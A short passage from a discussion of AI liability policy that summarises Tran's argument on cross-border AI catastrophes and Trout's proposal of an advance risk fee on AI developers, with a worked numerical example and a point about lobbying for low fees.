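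An AI catastrophe could also cross borders. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that the worst harms would exceed any one country's capacity to respond and compensate victims. Tran examines international schemes that share such costs, including those for nuclear accidents, but thinks rivalry between countries over AI would make a similar agreement difficult.

Trout accepts that governments, like developers, couldn't pay for human extinction, but a fee charged in advance could still make developers more careful because it would work as a tax on risk. If a developer's systems had a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, the government could charge the developer $1.6 billion a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $800 million a year. But a government that will never have to pay the claim loses no money by setting the fee too low, and developers would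 have a strong reason to lobby for a low fee.
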